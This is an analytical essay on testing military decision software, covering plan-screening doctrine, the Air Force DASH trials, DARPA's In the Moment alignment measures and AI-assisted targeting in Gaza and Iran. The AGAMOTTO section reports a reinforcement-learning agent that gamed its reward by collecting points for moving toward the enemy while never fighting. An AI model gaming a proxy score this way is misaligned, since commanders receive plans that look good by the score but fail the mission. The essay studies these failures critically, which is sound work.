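Under US Army doctrine, staff officers screen each course of action before they compare it with the others. A plan is feasible if the unit has the time, space and resources to carry it out, and acceptable if the likely gain justifies the losses and risk. It is suitable if it would accomplish the mission as the commander intends. A complete plan covers the whole mission, including who does what, when and where. The staff also checks that the plans are distinguishable, so that the commander isn't choosing among versions of the same idea.

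Checking whether a plan is feasible is largely arithmetic. If the tanks would run out of fuel halfway, the plan is infeasible no matter who judges it. Acceptability, however, depends on how much the judge thinks the objective is worth.

Several plans may pass all five tests. Staffs often rank these plans with a decision matrix, in which they score each plan on several criteria, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. In an invented example, a relief force has three ways to reach a surrounded garrison. Scores run from 1 to 5, with 5 the best. Civilian safety has a weight of 2, and fuel and wear on vehicles has a weight of 1.

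| Plan | Speed | Civilian safety | Fuel and wear | Total if speed has a weight of 3 | Total if speed has a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road through a village | 5 | 1 | 4 | 21 | 11 |
| River track past the village | 4 | 3 | 2 | 20 | 12 |
| Long detour | 2 | 5 | 2 | 18 | 14 |

Changing the weight of speed from 3 to 1 reverses the ranking, although the roads and the enemy are the same. At a weight of 2, all three plans tie on 16. A staff that sets the weights after seeing the scores can therefore get the answer it wants. Adding the scores also lets a plan make up for a terrible score on civilian safety by being fast, which is a good reason to test acceptability first.

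### Panels, simulations and luck

Experienced officers who had no part in the planning can also score the plans. They should be blind to whether a person or a program wrote each one. Unless every plan is in the same format, the layout could reveal which ones a program wrote.

Researchers also need to know how far the raters agree, and a simple percentage can be misleading. Suppose two officers each pass 90% of a set of plans. If they marked the plans at random, they would both pass 81% and both fail 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

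kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the officers actually agree on 90% of the plans, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Small panels make disagreement hard to interpret. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026), three Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots rated 15 answers about fighter tactics from three language models on a scale from 1 to 5. On a question about the main advantage of flying as a pair, two models averaged 4.67 and the third averaged 4.00, a difference of two marks out of a possible 15. The reported spread means that the pilots gave the third model's answer a 3, a 4 and a 5. A panel would probably disagree more about battle plans than about this question, which a standard manual covers.

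Instead of having raters score a plan, a simulation can test it against a simulated enemy. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) describes a wargaming tool that used a genetic algorithm to suggest changes to an existing course of action. The algorithm varies a plan many times and builds on the best versions. Such a tool can try far more variations than a staff could, but someone has to set the criteria for ranking them.

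Simulated battles also involve luck, which can lead to outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out. Unlike hindsight bias, it doesn't depend on believing that the result was predictable. An assessor may accept that nobody could have foreseen an ambush and still mark down the officer who drove into it. In the earlier road example, the two routes had 80% and 50% chances of being clear. If a simulator ran each route once, there would be a 10% chance (0.5 × 0.2) that the worse choice succeeded and the better one failed, and a 50% chance that both got the same result. Assessors can reduce the effect of luck on scores by running each plan many times, or by marking the plans before anyone sees a result. The law also judges commanders on the information they had at the time.

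### Three trials in Las Vegas

In each two-week DASH trial, programmers worked with air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control room. The programmers wrote software for one part of the battle managers' work and used their advice to improve it.

| Trial in 2025 | Task | People | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April | Decide which actions are possible, permissible and desirable | Baseline | Three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error" |
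| DASH-2, July | Match weapons to targets | Three plans in about 16 minutes | Ten plans in about 8 seconds, some of them unworkable |
| DASH-3, September | Write courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48% viable | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best system |

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, gives the clearest description of a trial's design. In DASH-1, battle managers first worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. Average decision time fell sevenfold. Practice on the first scenario may explain some of the gain, though probably not most of it.

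The figures for DASH-2 in the table come from Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team behind the trials. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes him as saying that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* includes his example that the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without taking account of cloud. Someone would have to compare the sensor with the forecast to notice the error.

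The reported speed gains for DASH-2 differ. By Claude's figures, the software was 120 times faster at producing a set of plans, or 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, said recommendations came 16 times faster, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. A battle manager told the same outlet that the unaided process took about 10 minutes, not 16 minutes. Ohlund's figure may cover more than the software's computing time, but the Air Force has not publicly explained the difference.

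DASH-3 used American, Canadian and British operators, and software from six companies and one Air Force team. The problems ranged from standard ones, such as planning an airstrike, to more obscure ones, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports the 97% and 48% figures and quotes Ohlund saying his team saw no hallucinations, the false or irrelevant outputs that language models sometimes produce.

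### What the 97% can support

The public accounts of DASH-3 leave out who judged the plans, what criteria defined "viability and tactical validity", how many plans the judges saw, and whether they knew which ones came from software. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* interprets the measure as whether a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces, which would make it mostly a test of feasibility.

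If the percentages are simple shares rounded to the nearest whole number, the judges saw at least 29 plans from the best system and at least 21 from people. At those minimums, 28 of the system's plans and 10 of the people's passed. Even with samples that small, the gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the plans were independent. They may not have been, because a program's plans for one problem tend to share strengths and mistakes.

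A more serious problem is that the Air Force compared its best machine with typical humans. The public accounts give no viability figures for the other six systems. Picking the winner afterwards also inflates its score. If all seven systems wrote 30 plans each, and each system's long-run viability rate was 85%, the best score would average about 93% through luck alone. This effect is much too small to explain a gap of 49 percentage points, and a buyer will naturally want the best system. But the buyer should test it again on new problems, against the best human team as well as the average one.

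Conditions also favoured the software, as Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software both received about 20 pages of briefing material. The company with the best system had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. People often forgot or misremembered the details under pressure, while Ohlund said the software did not forget them.

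Like the trials, a real war would put junior people under stress and give them unfamiliar problems. But a headquarters might not have clean data, and it would have specialists to consult.

The trial may also have missed the kind of mistake that Claude described. Henley reports that the organisers could not fully include weather in the simulation, so staff announced effects such as airfield closures themselves. Unless the judges separately checked that each sensor suited the cloud conditions, a plan with the same fault as in DASH-2 could have passed.

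Even a perfect viability score would show only that every plan passed. Ashley Nguyen, an Air Force lieutenant who took part, described some of the software's output as "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on but not finished. The pass rates do not rule out that the human teams' best plan was better than any of the software's. A commander also needs only one good plan. If a staff writes three independent plans and each has a 48% chance of being viable, the chance that at least one is viable is 1 − 0.52³, or 86%. The staff would then have to recognise which plan was viable, and the published results do not measure how well people did that, with or without software.

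Finally, the Air Force is reporting on its own programme. Its officials have been quite open about the limitations, and Ohlund and Claude volunteered some of the best reasons for caution. But outsiders can't check the comparison without the plans, the judges' marks and the results for every system. For now, DASH-3 is fairly good evidence that one program, given clean data, could keep track of practical constraints better than people working under stress, but much weaker evidence that commanders would make better decisions using the program.

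### Three hundred plans for one problem

In DASH-2, two companies' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Ohlund said that about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and that a single fix to its algorithm would have raised the figure above 90%. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes the software's accuracy as on par with that of people. The public accounts don't make clear whether the company with the 70% figure was one of the two that produced more than 6,000 solutions. If it was, about 90 of the 300 plans for a typical problem would be invalid.

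The number of plans is not much of a burden for a battle manager who will accept any workable one. The manager would start at the top of the software's ranked list and, if valid plans were no more common there than at the bottom, would have to check 1.4 plans on average to find one that worked. Checking all 300 plans generated for a single problem would take five hours at a minute per plan.

But subtle errors can get past a check. If 30 of every 100 plans are bad, and the manager catches 80% of those and never rejects a good one, 70 good plans and 6 bad ones would pass, so about 8% of the accepted plans would be unworkable. With 97% valid plans, the figure would fall to about 0.6%. This assumes that the manager stays just as alert when errors become rare, which the experiments on automation bias give some reason to doubt.

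Nobody can carefully compare 210 viable plans during a battle, so the software's ranking will determine which ones a person reads. Ohlund said the software could rank its recommendations by the commander's intent and the changing situation. To do so, it has to weigh speed, risk and cost against one another, as the decision matrix does, but the user may not see the weights. Many of the 300 plans may also differ only in which aircraft carries the bomb, and a staff applying the doctrinal test would merge those.

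Ohlund sees an advantage in having so many options, because some remain open as the situation changes. That makes sense if an airfield closes and the software can immediately offer a plan that doesn't use it. Even then, the commander might be better off seeing three clearly different plans first, with the rest kept in reserve.

DefenseScoop reports that the software often explained its rankings, and that the explanations made battle managers more confident. As in the maze experiments, explanations should help most when they are quick to check. If an explanation listed the weapon's sensor next to the cloud forecast, a manager could catch the infrared mistake in seconds.

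### The trials of 2026

In May 2026, the Air Force combined three kinds of software into one process that runs from identifying possible actions to writing a plan. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that operators acted as "expert evaluators" of the software, with the developers sitting directly behind them. This arrangement is bad for blind judging, although it helps developers fix the software quickly. One captain said his team could complete five or six tasks with the software in roughly the time it had previously needed for one. Ohlund said data analysis was still under way, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, and the published accounts give no viability figures.

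Joining systems together makes it more important to measure the quality of the final plan. If each of three steps were right 90% of the time, and any error spoiled the plan, only 73% of plans would be sound.

The Air Force ran another DASH trial in July 2026. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes software that showed developers and operators measurements of the process after each run, with or without the companies' tools. Again, there are no public figures for the quality of the plans. Ohlund said the trials were moving towards ambiguous problems in which people must weigh trade-offs "when there is no perfect answer". Such problems are more like the decisions commanders face, but a pass mark is least useful for them, because several plans will pass and people will disagree about which drawbacks to accept. Software that ranks such plans needs a score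 that combines the drawbacks.

### What AGAMOTTO's score rewards

A US Army prototype shows what such a score can hide. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a tool that would let a small-unit leader rehearse a plan in simulation or have software look for a better one. The software uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions repeatedly and learns to choose those that earn more points. In the first tests, a squad of about ten soldiers had to destroy an enemy squad of similar size in a simulation of a training village in California.

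| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Destroying the enemy squad | +5 |
| Losing the whole friendly squad | −5 |
| Each enemy killed | +0.45 |
| Each friendly soldier killed | −0.50 |
| Each decision that brings the squad closer to the enemy | +0.002 |
| Each decision that takes it farther away | −0.0008 |

There is also a small penalty for bumping into obstacles. If the points simply add up, and movement is left aside for a moment, destroying ten enemy soldiers at the cost of nine friendly ones scores:

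5 + (10 × 0.45) − (9 × 0.50) = +5

Withdrawing with nobody hurt scores about 0, though the total would fall to −4 if the squad moved away at every one of the 5,000 steps allowed in a run. A victory with nine deaths scores higher than a withdrawal with none. A commander might agree with that ranking if the enemy squad were about to overrun a hospital, but probably not if it were on a routine patrol. Each of the first nine deaths subtracts 0.5 points, and the tenth would subtract 5.5 because the squad would also be lost. The published list contains no points for harm to civilians, although the fighting takes place in a village.

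The tiny rewards for movement matter most. A squad that moved closer to the enemy at all 5,000 steps would earn 10 points, while killing every enemy without losing anyone earns 9.5, plus whatever the squad gained on the way. Corbett trained five versions of the software, and the three with the highest scores averaged between 7.75 and 8.66 points. In all three, the squad killed nobody and lost nobody, and had apparently learned to collect points for approaching the enemy. The only version that recorded any enemy kills had no points for individual deaths and averaged 2.04.

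Corbett attributes the failure to training that settled too early on a local optimum, and concludes that this kind of learning is probably not enough by itself. He proposes starting from the leader's plan and having the software improve it. That might greatly reduce the searching needed, but the software would still measure improvement by the same mission rewards.

Corbett uses these points to train an early prototype and doesn't present them as the Army's view of what a soldier's life is worth. The simulation is also crude because soldiers can't take cover inside buildings or call for artillery. But a leader who saw only the total would have picked a plan that failed the mission. With separate figures for enemy losses, friendly losses and time, the leader would have seen the problem immediately and could then have decided how much weight to give each. Under a short deadline, a commander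 may want software to make that trade-off as well. DARPA has tried to judge such software by how closely its choices match those of people the commander trusts.

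## DARPA's In the Moment: measuring agreement with trusted decision-makers

Two experienced medics can disagree about which of two casualties to treat first without either making a mistake. In the Moment (ITM), a programme DARPA announced in 2022, tries to evaluate software in such cases, where there is no agreed right answer. Researchers measure how closely the software's choices match the priorities of a person the user trusts, then test whether people are more willing to hand decisions to the software when the match is close.

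DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) traces the idea to medical imaging, where radiologists may disagree about the exact edge of an organ. Researchers there count software's outline as comparable to a human's if it falls within the range of outlines that radiologists drew. The analogy is imperfect because the organ does have an edge, which the radiologists are all trying to find, whereas medics who disagree about whom to save may want different things. Software that averaged the medics' choices might satisfy none of them, so ITM aims for software that can follow the priorities of one person or group.

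DARPA gave the measuring, building and testing to different companies. According to DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), Raytheon BBN and SoarTech measure people's priorities, Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research write the software, and CACI runs the evaluation.

### Turning answers into a profile

The programme calls these priorities key decision-maker attributes, and its researchers have tried several sets of them. The table draws on *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024), *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025), and the evaluators' slides, *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues).

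| Attribute | What a medic with a high score tends to do | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Follow the rules even when an exception looks sensible | Hu and colleagues |
| Fairness | Treat patients alike, whatever their identity, group or past actions | Hu and colleagues |
| Risk aversion | Choose the option with the narrower range of outcomes | Hu and colleagues |
| Continuing care | Stay with the current patient | Hu and colleagues |
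| Utilitarianism | Try to save the most people, even if that means withholding care from some | Hu and colleagues |
| Moral desert, later merit focus | Favour patients who acted well or did not cause the situation | Hu and colleagues; McVay and colleagues |
| Volume of life | Put the number of survivors ahead of the most critical patient | Cohn and colleagues |
| Quality of life | Favour patients likely to function well afterwards | Cohn and colleagues |
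| Affiliation focus | Favour members of the medic's own unit | McVay and colleagues |
| Personal safety | Put the medic's own safety first in danger | McVay and colleagues |
| Search or stay | Look for more casualties instead of treating the current one | McVay and colleagues |

None of these attributes measures medical skill.

To build a profile, researchers give a medic short scenarios that set one priority against another. In one SoarTech scenario, the medic sees two casualties and picks one of five courses of action. Favouring the casualty more likely to survive raises the medic's score for volume of life, and favouring the more critical one lowers it. Cohn and his co-authors estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 answers per person in each scenario. They settled for fewer and used kernel density estimation, which smooths a few answers into a curve showing how often the medic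 leans each way. Unlike an average, the curve can distinguish a medic who always takes the middle position from one who swings between extremes.

### One choice under two profiles

The software then has to follow a profile. In Kitware's method, which Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, describe, a language model scores every option on each attribute from 0 to 1, writing a reason before each score. Simple arithmetic then selects the option with the smallest distance from the target profile:

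distance = √[(s₁ − t₁)² + (s₂ − t₂)² + …]

Here s is the option's score on an attribute and t is the target value for that attribute.

*ALIGN* (2025) describes a thief whose injuries are worse than those of the person who tried to stop him. Without a target profile, the software chose to treat the thief first because of his injuries, but with a target of high moral desert, it chose the other person. The example below uses the same choice with invented scores. Medic A's profile is 0.9 for protocol focus and 0.2 for moral desert, and medic B's is 0.5 and 0.8.

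| Treat first | Protocol focus | Moral desert | Distance from medic A | Distance from medic B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The thief | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| The person who tried to stop him | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.22 |

Software following medic A ranks the thief first for treatment, and software following medic B makes him wait. The formula has no term for how badly the thief is hurt, so if he were about to die and the language model gave the same scores, medic B's software would still make him wait, although medic B might not. Adams and co-authors note that a different formula could weight attributes by context, and Kitware has since added a step that predicts which attributes are relevant to a case.

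This design suits an audit because a reviewer who has the scores and the target can recompute the choice and see which score would have had to change to reverse it. The scores therefore explain the choice faithfully, though the written reasons may not reflect how the scores were produced. Kitware's earlier method was less suited to an audit. The language model answered the same question several times under opposite instructions, a weighted vote settled the choice, and the software randomly picked one of the reasons given for the winning answer.

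Hu and colleagues tested that earlier method on 62 written scenarios. They calculated alignment accuracy, the share of choices that matched the requested high or low setting of an attribute, and averaged it across attributes. The best model, a version of Llama 2, scored 83% for high settings and 86% for low ones, compared with about 50% for both without steering. The scenario writers made the link between answers and attributes obvious, so the test mainly shows that the model could follow an instruction about priorities. Utilitarianism and risk aversion were among the hardest attributes to steer, which matters because commanders regularly have to weigh lives and risks.

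Parallax used case-based reasoning instead. *Aligning to Human Decision-Makers in Military Medical Triage*, by Molineaux, Weber and colleagues, presents the approach. The software retrieves earlier triage decisions that fit both the casualty and the profile, then adapts them, so a reviewer could at least read those earlier decisions.

### What the alignment score measures

To compare a medic with the software, SoarTech uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If P is the medic's distribution, Q is the software's and M is the average of the two:

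divergence = ½ Σ P log₂(P ÷ M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q ÷ M)

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Cohn and colleagues do not give the formula that converts it into an alignment score, but their scores have an upper bound of 1, as they would if the formula were 1 − divergence.

Suppose a medic favours the option with more survivors in 80% of scenarios. Under that formula, software that did so in 50% would score 0.93, and software that did so in only 20%, roughly the opposite of the medic's priorities, would still score 0.72. A score of 0.93 therefore doesn't mean that the medic and the software agree on 93% of patients.

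The medic and the software can score 1 without agreeing on any scenario. If the medic favours saving more people in five scenarios out of ten and the software does so in the other five, their overall distributions are identical. SoarTech later developed a version that compares each answer with how a reference group answered the same question. This should make the profiles more accurate, but the new version still compares general tendencies.

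### Would medics delegate to it?

DARPA's main measure of trust is willingness to delegate. In SoarTech's experiments, participants saw decisions by anonymous decision-makers, rated how much they trusted each decision-maker, and said whether they would let it make similar decisions. They did not know whether a human or a machine had made the decisions, and they saw no explanations.

In the first such experiment, which had 32 participants, including military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics, alignment did not significantly predict trust for either volume of life or quality of life. The researchers then shortened the scenarios, added injury-severity scores and retrained the software. In the next study, alignment predicted trust and delegation for volume of life, but the results for quality of life remained weak. When the researchers rescored the same study with the reference-group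 method, alignment predicted both trust and delegation for both attributes. The new method may well be better, but changing a measure after a disappointing result makes a chance finding more likely, so the quality-of-life finding needs to be tested on a new sample.

CACI's evaluation has stronger results. It recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and analysed data from 64. Each person saw decisions made by software set to the profile closest to their own, by software set to the most distant profile, and by baseline software with no target profile.

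| Test | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, one attribute | 189 ratings from 63 people | r = 0.22, p = 0.002 |
| Trust, several attributes | 256 ratings from 64 people | r = 0.23, p < 0.001 |
| Choice between aligned and baseline software | 256 observations | 85% chose the aligned software; odds ratio 2.75, p < 0.001 |

The evaluators' slides are undated and do not name a phase. They include tests with several attributes, which match Kitware's description of phase two, so the results probably do not come only from phase one. The slides also list BBN and Kitware staff among the primary researchers, so the evaluation was not fully independent of the companies whose work it tested.

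A correlation of 0.22 means that alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust. This may overstate the relationship, because showing people the closest and most distant profiles makes an effect easier to find than among systems that all fit moderately well. The 85% is more impressive. Even if each medic counted as a single observation, the margin of error would be only about nine percentage points. But the medics had to choose one system or the other and could not keep the decision for themselves, so the figure shows which software they preferred rather than how often they would delegate.

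Kitware uses the same figures for two different measures. Its *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* gives the second-phase target as raising the preference for aligned over baseline software from 60% to 85%. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) presents these figures as the share of human decisions delegated to AI, which CACI's forced choice did not measure. Kitware also claims that its first-phase work showed AI can reliably reflect ethical judgement under pressure. CACI's slides support a narrower claim, that aligned software matched the target profiles significantly better than the baseline on all four attributes.

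*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025), by another team in the programme, tested whether explanations affect trust among 263 civilians with no medical training. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the software's choice matched the participant's own in a similar case (p = 0.02). Participants who had no explanation had 0.64 times the odds of those who could open one with a button, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.10). The paper concludes that explanations mattered most to people who already agreed with the software. But in its estimates, the lack of an explanation lowered the odds more among people who disagreed (about 36%) than among those who agreed (about 10%). That difference was not significant either (p = 0.36), so the pilot does not show that explanations mattered more to either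 group.

### From the desktop to virtual reality

To check that the profiles predicted more than medics' answers to written questions, CACI compared them with behaviour in virtual reality, where participants could move around and choose what to do. The profiles predicted the order in which people treated casualties, their evacuation decisions and how they tagged patients for priority. The slides also list effects involving proximity and a threat introduced during the scenario. These results are encouraging, but McVay and colleagues give no effect sizes, and a profile could be a statistically significant predictor of behaviour while still being wrong about many individual decisions.

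Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran its own trials with ITM's tools in October 2025, at bases in Colchester and Brize Norton. Its announcement, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, reports that the trials tested merit focus, affiliation focus, and quality and quantity of life, first on a desktop and then in virtual reality. Participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" they were judging was an AI. The announcement gives no results, but the trials could provide the new sample needed to check the quality-of-life finding.

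### The move to cybersecurity

DARPA originally planned for phase two to cover triage after mass-casualty events. According to Kitware, the phase began in April 2025 and extends the work to cybersecurity, where software has to weigh confidentiality, integrity and availability. If an intruder reaches a database of ammunition stocks, for example, disconnecting it protects the data but stops units from looking up what they have. One officer might disconnect it at once, while another might wait until a convoy had left.

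Kitware is testing defensive agents, some built on language models and others trained by reinforcement learning, in simulated networks. The aim is "human-off-the-loop" delegation, in which agents act without a person approving each action, so it goes beyond decision support. CACI's slides still list cyber defence as a possible future direction and report no results for it.

Cybersecurity could give the researchers measurable outcomes, which their triage experiments lack. After a simulated attack, they can record how much data leaked and how long a service was down. They could then check whether the software people preferred to delegate to also limited the damage.

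### Agreement is not correctness

Some triage decisions do have a wrong answer, and for these, matching a medic closely can be a disadvantage. Suppose a medic gets 80% of such two-way choices right. Software that copies the medic exactly always agrees with the medic and is right 80% of the time. Software that is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the medic's, agrees with the medic on only 74% of choices (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). Ranking the two by agreement would put the less accurate one first. The copy would also never warn the medic of a mistake.

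The programme addresses this by testing competence separately. Kitware (2025) describes an evaluation on more than 10,000 simulated casualties, each labelled according to standard triage protocols. This works well as long as the competence test comes first and software that fails it is excluded, much as a staff screens battle plans before ranking them. The test cannot help in cases the protocols do not cover, which are the cases DARPA created the programme to address.

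People may also trust software because it shares their prejudices. Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that software matched to a medic with a strong quality-of-life preference could give patients with severe disabilities lower priority. They want doctrine and ethics to limit how far software adapts to its user. Some of the attributes would need strict limits. Under the First Geneva Convention, medics may prioritize wounded soldiers only for urgent medical reasons, so software should not reproduce a habit of treating friends first when an enemy's wounds are more urgent.

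DARPA's phrase "trusted humans" suggests another safeguard, matching the software to a respected senior medic instead of the user. But CACI's experiment measured how closely software matched the person judging it. It showed that medics prefer software that decides as they do, but not whether they would accept software that decides as a better medic would.

A preference for delegating is also weak evidence that delegating is wise. In the experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, people identifying simulated enemies deferred to random AI advice so often that their accuracy fell by about 20%. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person deciding whether to delegate would weigh the agent's values, the accuracy of its beliefs and the actions open to it. For example, an agent with perfect values could still send the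 only ambulance to the wrong village because it misread a map.

*DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes the alignment score as a way to establish appropriate trust, and DARPA's *When should machines decide?* (2024) sets the aim of AI that people are "willing to trust" without being "foolish to do so". The published experiments address people's willingness to trust the AI. To test whether that trust is foolish, researchers would need to compare the decisions that medics delegated with those they kept, and count how many simulated patients survived.

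SoarTech's researchers suggest applying the method to other military decisions, including rules of engagement. A commander's profile would then have to include how much civilian harm the commander will accept for a given military gain. Software matched to a commander who tolerates high civilian harm would reflect that tolerance in every recommendation, and the commander would probably trust the software.

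## Target recommendations in Gaza and Iran

The Israeli and US armed forces keep secret the relevant records on the software they used in Gaza and Iran. Outsiders therefore can't identify the wrong recommendations and count how often people followed them, as researchers can in an experiment. Public knowledge of the Israeli systems comes mostly from anonymous officers and official denials. More has emerged about the US missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, because officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation have talked to reporters.

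### Gospel and Lavender

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) use a system called Gospel to recommend buildings as targets. Another system, Lavender, reportedly scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham, for an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. They said an officer might spend about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

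Abraham's sources also described an internal test on a sample, in which Lavender was correct in about 90% of cases. If that rate held for all 37,000 people it marked, about 3,700 were marked wrongly. Most of them were presumably men, so checking the target's sex would have caught few of the errors.

The IDF replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts are closer than they sound, because a database entry with a score beside it can influence an analyst much as a recommendation would, and a rule requiring independent examination doesn't show how long analysts spent on each target. The *Black Box Warfare* experiments found no automation bias among Israeli personnel, but the participants were not working through dozens of real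 targets a day.

A New York Times investigation in December 2024 found that on 7 October 2023 the military had authorised mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. Under that order, an attack on a correctly identified militant could also kill a family or everyone on a floor of a building. The finding corrected the emphasis of much of the early coverage, which had blamed the software for the number of civilian deaths.

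The IDF could settle most of the dispute with records it may already hold.

| Disputed point | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Whether Lavender proposed people as targets | Its dated output for each person, and the date that person joined the target list |
| How long officers spent on a target | The times at which each analyst and officer opened and closed the file |
| Whether they checked independently | The sources they opened and the notes they wrote before approval |
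| Whether they ever refused | Every recommendation, including the rejected ones |
| How accurate Lavender was | The sample test, with its definition of a militant and the names of those who judged the answers |

Approval times would need careful interpretation, because an officer who approved a file in 20 seconds may have been careless or may have been signing off a case that an analyst had spent a day preparing.

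### What the Maven Smart System does

The US military's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir Technologies, grew out of software that searched drone footage for possible militant hideouts. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, describes a platform that combines more than 150 data inputs and lets users coordinate an operation from targeting to command and control. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders can ask for lists of a given type of target, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and have the software rank them by strategic importance. Since late 2024, Maven has also included Claude, a language model from Anthropic. None of the officials' accounts links Claude specifically to the Minab strike.

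A proposed target traditionally passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (who work up targets and match weapons to them), lawyers, commanders and launch crews. The military calls this sequence the kill chain. Maven now comes after the first intelligence inputs and before the later reviews. The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data, as Croxton reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

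Maven's supporters mostly cite speed and staffing. A 2024 CSET study reported that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, could do with about 20 people the targeting work that took about 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Before the attack on Iran, according to people involved in the Pentagon's investigation, Maven did in several minutes much of the target-list preparation that had taken staff hours in earlier wars. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) gives the campaign's total as 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. It also cites a claim in the book *Project Maven* that the programme has since reached 5,000 targets in a single day.

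These figures are weak evidence of how long anyone spent reviewing a target. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, but that is the pace of the attacks. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets during those 24 hours, whereas the officials in the Bloomberg account describe staff preparing the list in the days before. The timing matters for Minab, because staff working on a list before a war can remove a building without exposing anyone to an incoming missile.

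The figures also leave out errors. When 20 people handle as many targets as 2,000 once did, there are one per cent as many people who might notice that a building is a school. Good software could make up for that, but only if it is designed to check for such errors.

### How a school remained a naval base

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Two Tomahawk missiles hit the building and its grounds on a Saturday morning, at the start of the Iranian school week, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites different counts from Amnesty International (156 dead, including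 120 children) and Iranian state media (168 children and 14 teachers).

The building had once been part of the base, which is why it was in the US targeting database at all.

| Date | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The building and the base form one compound | Satellite images |
| 2013 to 2017 | Walls and a separate entrance divide them | Satellite images, though analysts differ on the year |
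| 2018 | Painted walls, a football pitch and play markings are visible | Commercial satellite image |
| 2019 | An analyst records changes at the site in a tool with no link to the main database | Unnamed people familiar with the investigation |
| After 2019 | Others review the building several times and nobody corrects the entry | Unnamed people familiar with the investigation |
| December 2025 | Dozens of people are in the yard, apparently playing | Satellite image |
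| February 2026 | The site enters Maven as an IRGC facility and comes out as a target for the first day | Unnamed officials involved in the investigation |

The images are the firmest evidence because anyone can buy and inspect pictures of the site. KTNV reports that the Associated Press did its own analysis and found that the school, like other places hit that day, had features visible from the air that could have identified it as civilian. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the school may still have had ties to the IRGC navy. Such ties would not by themselves make a school a lawful target, because a building's legal status depends on what it contributes to military action.

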